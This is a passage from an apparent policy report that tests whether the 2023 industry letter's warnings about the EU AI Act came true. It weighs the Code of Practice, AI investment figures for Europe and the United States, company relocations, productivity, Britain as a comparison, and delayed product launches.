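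Rights groups also objected in 2026, in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, that the Commission had not produced an impact assessment for the Omnibus. If so, the remark in the recitals about a heavier burden shows that lawmakers had become convinced of the problem, but it does not measure the cost. The recitals also attribute the burden to missing standards and authorities, which is a weaker claim than saying that the duties themselves were disproportionate.

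The opposite criticism came from people who think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. This understates the change for machinery, but it is broadly right about other high-risk systems, whose makers will face most of the original requirements when the new dates arrive. On this reading, the EU has postponed the argument until the end of 2027 without accepting the companies' view of the law.

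### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is better evidence than the delays of how the companies discussed in the 2023 letter have responded to the law. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it over about ten months, with comments from nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups. It was due in May 2025 and came out on 10 July, a week after the executives' appeal. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

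The organisations behind the July 2025 letter against delay complained that industry had heavily influenced the Code. Whether or not the influence was excessive, the process was close to what the 2023 signatories had requested.

Mistral signed the Code, although Mensch had asked for a pause on the same duties weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, since one argument for the pause was that the Code was missing. Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Mistral's signature suggests that it found the final rules tolerable. It is weaker evidence that the rules are cheap to follow, because a signatory can also expect an easier relationship with the regulator.

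Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. Companies that signed have less protection than a harmonised standard would give them. Marcelin notes that only such a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

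The Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A disputed case is unlikely to end in a fine within four months, so it is too early to judge how costly strict enforcement would be for a company like Mistral.

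## Whether companies, investment and productivity moved as predicted

Investors put considerably more money into European AI after 2023 rather than withdrawing, but American investment grew so much faster that Europe ended up much further behind. Companies that have left Europe and publicly blamed AI rules are hard to find. The productivity gap with the United States has also widened, but most of it is older than the AI Act, and there is no good estimate of how much AI contributes to it.

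### Investment in Europe and the United States

The usual source for AI investment figures is the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). It counts private investment, meaning venture capital and other private funding, in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) explains that this measure leaves out public money, listed companies and firms' internal spending, and that a single large deal can distort a year's figure.

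| Year | Europe ($ billion) | United States ($ billion) | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 12.8 | about 55.1 | 4.3 times |
| 2023 | 11.0 | 67.2 | 6.1 times |
| 2024 | 19.4 | 109.1 | 5.6 times |
| 2025 | 20.9 | 285.9 | 13.7 times |

The 2023 figures come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which counted the EU and Britain. The 2022 figures are calculated from the changes it gives for 2023, a fall of 14.1% in Europe and a rise of 22.1% in the United States. Later editions count Europe as a whole, and the underlying database keeps growing. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts European growth in 2024 at 60%, which implies about $12.1 billion for 2023 instead of $11.0 billion. Europe's rise in 2024 was therefore somewhat smaller than the table suggests.

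Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that investment grew by 7.2% in Europe and by 160.2% in the United States in 2025. If European investment had grown at the American rate, it would have reached about $50 billion.

This table can support two opposite verdicts on the letter. The signatories warned that investors could withdraw their capital, but on these figures they did not, since the European total was at least 70% higher in 2025 than in 2023. Europe did fall behind, however, because the American lead more than doubled in a single year. In 2023, European investment fell while American investment rose, which could support the signatories' warning. But the worldwide total also fell that year, and Europe more than made up its loss in 2024, the year the EU published the law.

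The gap is much wider in generative AI, which is closer to what the letter was about. European companies raised $0.7 billion in 2023, $1.5 billion in 2024 and $3.2 billion in 2025, while American companies raised $22.5 billion, $29.0 billion and $163.6 billion. American companies therefore raised about 30 times as much as European ones in 2023, 19 times as much in 2024 and 51 times as much in 2025, even though the European total more than quadrupled over the period.

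OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion round, both listed by Stanford HAI for 2025, account for part of the jump. Without them, the overall American lead would still have been about elevenfold.

Investment flows also count against a withdrawal of capital. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* counts the EU separately from Britain, unlike Stanford's regional totals. AI companies in the EU received $15.8 billion in venture capital in 2025, while EU investors put $14.5 billion into AI companies worldwide, so slightly more came in than went out. S&P Global (2026) found that private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies that year, 83.3% more than in 2024 and more than they sent to the United States. The number of deals fell from 438 to 392.

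### Why other figures look better, and what happened in 2026

Dealroom's *State of AI in Europe* (2026) reports record European AI funding of $21.8 billion in 2025, up 58%. That total is close to Stanford's, but 58% growth implies about $13.8 billion for 2024, compared with Stanford's $19.4 billion. The most likely reason for the gap is that Dealroom counts only venture capital, while Stanford includes private equity and other private deals, but neither publishes enough detail to reconcile the figures. The report argues that Europe needs more venture funding, which would benefit its co-publisher, the Dutch technology investor Prosus.

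Investment picked up sharply in 2026. *L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that Atomico, a London venture firm, expects European tech start-ups of all kinds to raise $81 billion in 2026, 62% more than in 2025. American start-ups had raised $450 billion by the end of September. Atomico puts the American lead at 7.4 times, up from 3.4 times in 2017. Atomico's founder, Niklas Zennström, signed the 2023 letter, so the firm is not a neutral observer of Europe's problems, but as a venture firm it also has reasons to promote European tech.

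In the third quarter, North America's lead shrank to about three times. Crunchbase data reported in *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) show that European AI companies raised $18.8 billion and North American ones $61 billion. The lead shrank mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic did not raise new giant rounds. They had raised $110 billion and $65 billion earlier in the year, together more than twice what Atomico expects for all of European tech in 2026. The funding gap is a poor test of European law because it depends so much on when these two companies raise money.

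The European total also depends heavily on a few large deals. Four companies took close to 40% of all start-up funding that quarter: Mistral, the British data-centre company Nscale, and the German defence companies Helsing and Quantum Systems. The AI Act does not cover purely military systems, so the funding for the last two is weak evidence of how investors feel about the Act. In November a $5 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, drove the month's European total to €11.9 billion, according to Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026).

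### Which companies moved

The clearest departure is Bird, an Amsterdam company that sells messaging software to businesses. Its chief executive, Robert Vis, told Reuters in February 2025 that it would move most of its operations out of Europe, to New York, Singapore and Dubai, because European regulation would block innovation in AI. He also complained that skilled staff were hard to find. Bird does not develop large foundation models, and the duties for such models had not yet begun when he spoke. Its plan fits the prediction that companies that use AI might leave, but this is a single case, and regulation was not the only reason Vis gave.

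Surveys of intentions suggested that there would be more departures. In 2022 appliedAI, a Munich AI initiative, asked 113 European AI start-ups about the draft Act, and 16% said they were considering either leaving the EU or giving up AI development. The survey didn't separate these two responses, and considering a move doesn't commit a company to making it. The survey also took place before the Parliament added its rules for foundation models.

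European start-ups have been moving to America for a long time. According to Mario Draghi's 2024 report, 40 of the 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 18% of the tech companies that raise seed money in Europe are based elsewhere, and that the share is around 30% from the third large funding round onwards. It proposes employee share ownership, faster visas and easier movement of staff, none of which concerns AI rules.

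Mistral, the signatory with the most to lose from Article 28b, stayed in Paris:

| Date | Amount raised | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Parliament votes for its draft |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Negotiators reach a deal |
| June 2024 | €600 million | Final text agreed, not yet published |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | Duties for models in force |
| Third quarter of 2026 | €3 billion | Commission gains the power to fine |

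The rounds total almost €5.8 billion. American venture firms led the second and third, so foreign investors were willing to back a European model developer while the EU was settling the law. According to OECD, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the 2025 round. Dina calls the 2026 round the largest venture round ever for a European company.

Mistral may not be typical, because it sells itself as a European alternative to the American labs, which makes moving to California unattractive whatever the rules are. Yann LeCun, another signatory, was freer to choose where to base AMI Labs, and he chose Paris after the Act's duties for AI models had begun to apply. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, the largest seed round on Dealroom's European list.

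Some companies have expanded in the EU rather than leaving it. OpenAI opened offices in Paris and Munich, and Anthropic announced offices in the same two cities in November 2025. That month Google said it would spend $6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in Germany from 2026 to 2029, according to Stanford HAI. These investments show that American companies want European customers, but not that any company would choose to train a frontier model in the EU.

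AI workers did not leave in large numbers either, at least in Germany. LinkedIn data in the Stanford reports show that Germany had a net gain of 1.04 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2023 and 2.13 in 2024. The United States had net gains of 0.40 and 1.07 in the same years, and France's net gain in 2023 was close to zero. Dealroom finds that the net flow of AI talent from Europe to the United States is at its lowest in a decade.

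### Productivity and the use of AI

Output per hour has grown faster in the United States than in the euro area since 2023. In the US nonfarm business sector, it grew by roughly 2% in 2023 and between 2% and 3% in each of the next two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Eurostat's figures for the whole euro-area economy show a small fall in 2023 and a slow recovery since. The two series differ somewhat in coverage, but the gap in growth is too large for that to explain.

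Most of the productivity gap between the EU and the United States predates the AI Act. The European Central Bank calculated that output per hour rose by 0.9% in the euro area and 6.7% in the United States between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2024, just before the Act entered into force that August. According to Draghi's report, EU productivity had reached about 95% of the American level in 1995 and has since fallen below 80%. Draghi attributed most of the divergence to the tech sector. Excluding that sector, EU productivity growth over the past two decades roughly matched that of the United States. This supports the signatories' general point that a region without strong technology companies suffers economically, but Europe had fallen behind well before anyone proposed to regulate foundation models.

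There is no reliable figure for AI's share of the recent gap. Stanford HAI cites studies that found productivity gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, but describes the evidence for whole economies as early and mixed. If AI has barely begun to show up in American productivity figures, European AI rules cannot yet explain much of the difference.

European companies are using AI more. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports that 8.1% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used it in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Bulgaria was at only 8.55% under the same AI Act, so national conditions matter a great deal.

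A comparison with America is harder, because the US Census Bureau includes smaller firms in its survey and asks a different question. The consulting firm McKinsey asks the same question everywhere. In its 2024 survey, which Stanford HAI reproduces, 80% of respondents in Europe and 82% in North America said that their organisation used AI, up from 57% and 61% a year earlier. McKinsey's European figure is about six times Eurostat's for the same year, so its respondents are not typical businesses. Still, the survey shows no sign of European firms losing ground. However, they mostly use American AI, a dependence the signatories had wanted to avoid.

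### Other explanations for the gap

The first alternative explanation is a shortage of late-stage capital. Dealroom finds that Europe and the United States each produce about 900 new venture-backed AI companies a year, but that in 2025 late-stage companies raised $12 billion in Europe and $141 billion in the United States. Foreign investors, mostly American, supply over half of Europe's late-stage money. If the AI Act were the main problem, Europe would probably also have fewer new companies, since small firms find compliance hardest.

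That argument has two weak points. First, the Act's heaviest duties for models apply only to very large ones, so they could in principle deter investment at the late stage, where Europe is weak. Second, the parity in start-ups depends on whose count is used. Stanford HAI found 447 newly funded AI companies in Europe in 2024 and 1,143 in the United States.

Europe's divided market is another possible explanation. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that 70% of founders consider Europe too restrictive for a new tech company. The main obstacles it names are fragmented markets, access to finance and complicated taxes, so the figure is weak evidence for the letter's argument. Energy also matters, especially for data centres. Draghi's report found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones.

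Investors also blame regulation. In Atomico's *State of European Tech 2025*, Zennström names over-regulation as one of three core problems, alongside difficulty keeping talent and a shortage of growth capital. In appliedAI's 2022 survey, 11 of the 15 venture investors expected the AI Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. That sample is very small, and the investors were forecasting the effects of a draft.

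### Britain as a comparison

Britain is in Europe but outside the AI Act. If the Act were driving investors away, British AI companies should have done better than those in France and Germany. The Stanford reports give these totals for private AI investment:

| Country | 2023 ($ billion) | 2025 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.69 | 4.36 | +158% |
| Germany | 1.91 | 3.89 | +104% |
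| Britain | 3.78 | 5.90 | +56% |
| Sweden | 1.89 | 0.97 | −49% |
| United States | 67.22 | 285.88 | +325% |

On these figures, Britain grew more slowly than the two largest EU economies and, like them, fell far behind the United States. Mistral's 2025 round makes up nearly half of the French total, which would have grown even without it.

Britain looks stronger in other data. The OECD estimates that British AI companies received $13.8 billion in venture capital in 2025, more than double Stanford's figure and almost as much as the whole EU received, though three deals made up about half of the British total. In the first half of 2026, British tech companies of all kinds raised €18.7 billion, compared with €6.3 billion in Germany and €6.0 billion in France, according to Tech.eu's *More capital, fewer deals* (2026).

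The comparison is largely inconclusive, because Britain led Europe in AI investment long before the Act, with deeper capital markets and Google DeepMind in London. British companies must also follow the Act when they sell in the EU, and Britain kept most of the EU's data-protection law. The figures do suggest that doing without the Act would not have been enough to keep up with the United States.

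### Compliance costs and delayed products

The best-known compliance cost figures are forecasts for high-risk systems. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That would hurt a start-up with ten employees but hardly matter to Siemens. The negotiators dropped this requirement for foundation models, which probably saved smaller developers a significant sum.

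Delayed products are a more visible cost of European regulation. Companies or regulators usually traced the delays to other laws:

| Product | Delay in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, about two months after its wide international launch | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | Arrived in March 2025, some 18 months after the American launch | Data protection |
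| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch | Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models | Licence excluded EU companies and residents in 2024 | Mainly data protection |

OpenAI's video generator Sora also reached the EU almost three months late, at the end of February 2025. Britain waited just as long, so the AI Act alone can't explain that delay. The Llama case is the most relevant to the letter, because European firms could not legally build on those models. It supports the signatories' worry about companies that use AI, but not their view that the AI Act would be to blame.

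### What data-protection law did to investment

The nearest causal evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In a 2018 working paper, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. The change in the gap between them measures the law's effect if both would otherwise have followed the same trend. They found 17.6% fewer deals a week in the EU and a 39.6% drop in the amount raised in an average deal.

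The GDPR study is a good reason to take the signatories' warning seriously, because it shows that a European digital law can deter investors. But it covers only the law's first months, when uncertainty was greatest. The AI Act's model rules also apply to far fewer companies than the GDPR, which covers almost every company that handles personal data.

Repeating the study for the AI Act would be difficult. The Act's duties started on several dates, and the EU moved some of them. Investors may also have reacted to drafts years before any duty applied. The larger problem is that two American laboratories can raise $175 billion in six months, so a comparison with the United States no longer shows what would have happened in Europe without the law.
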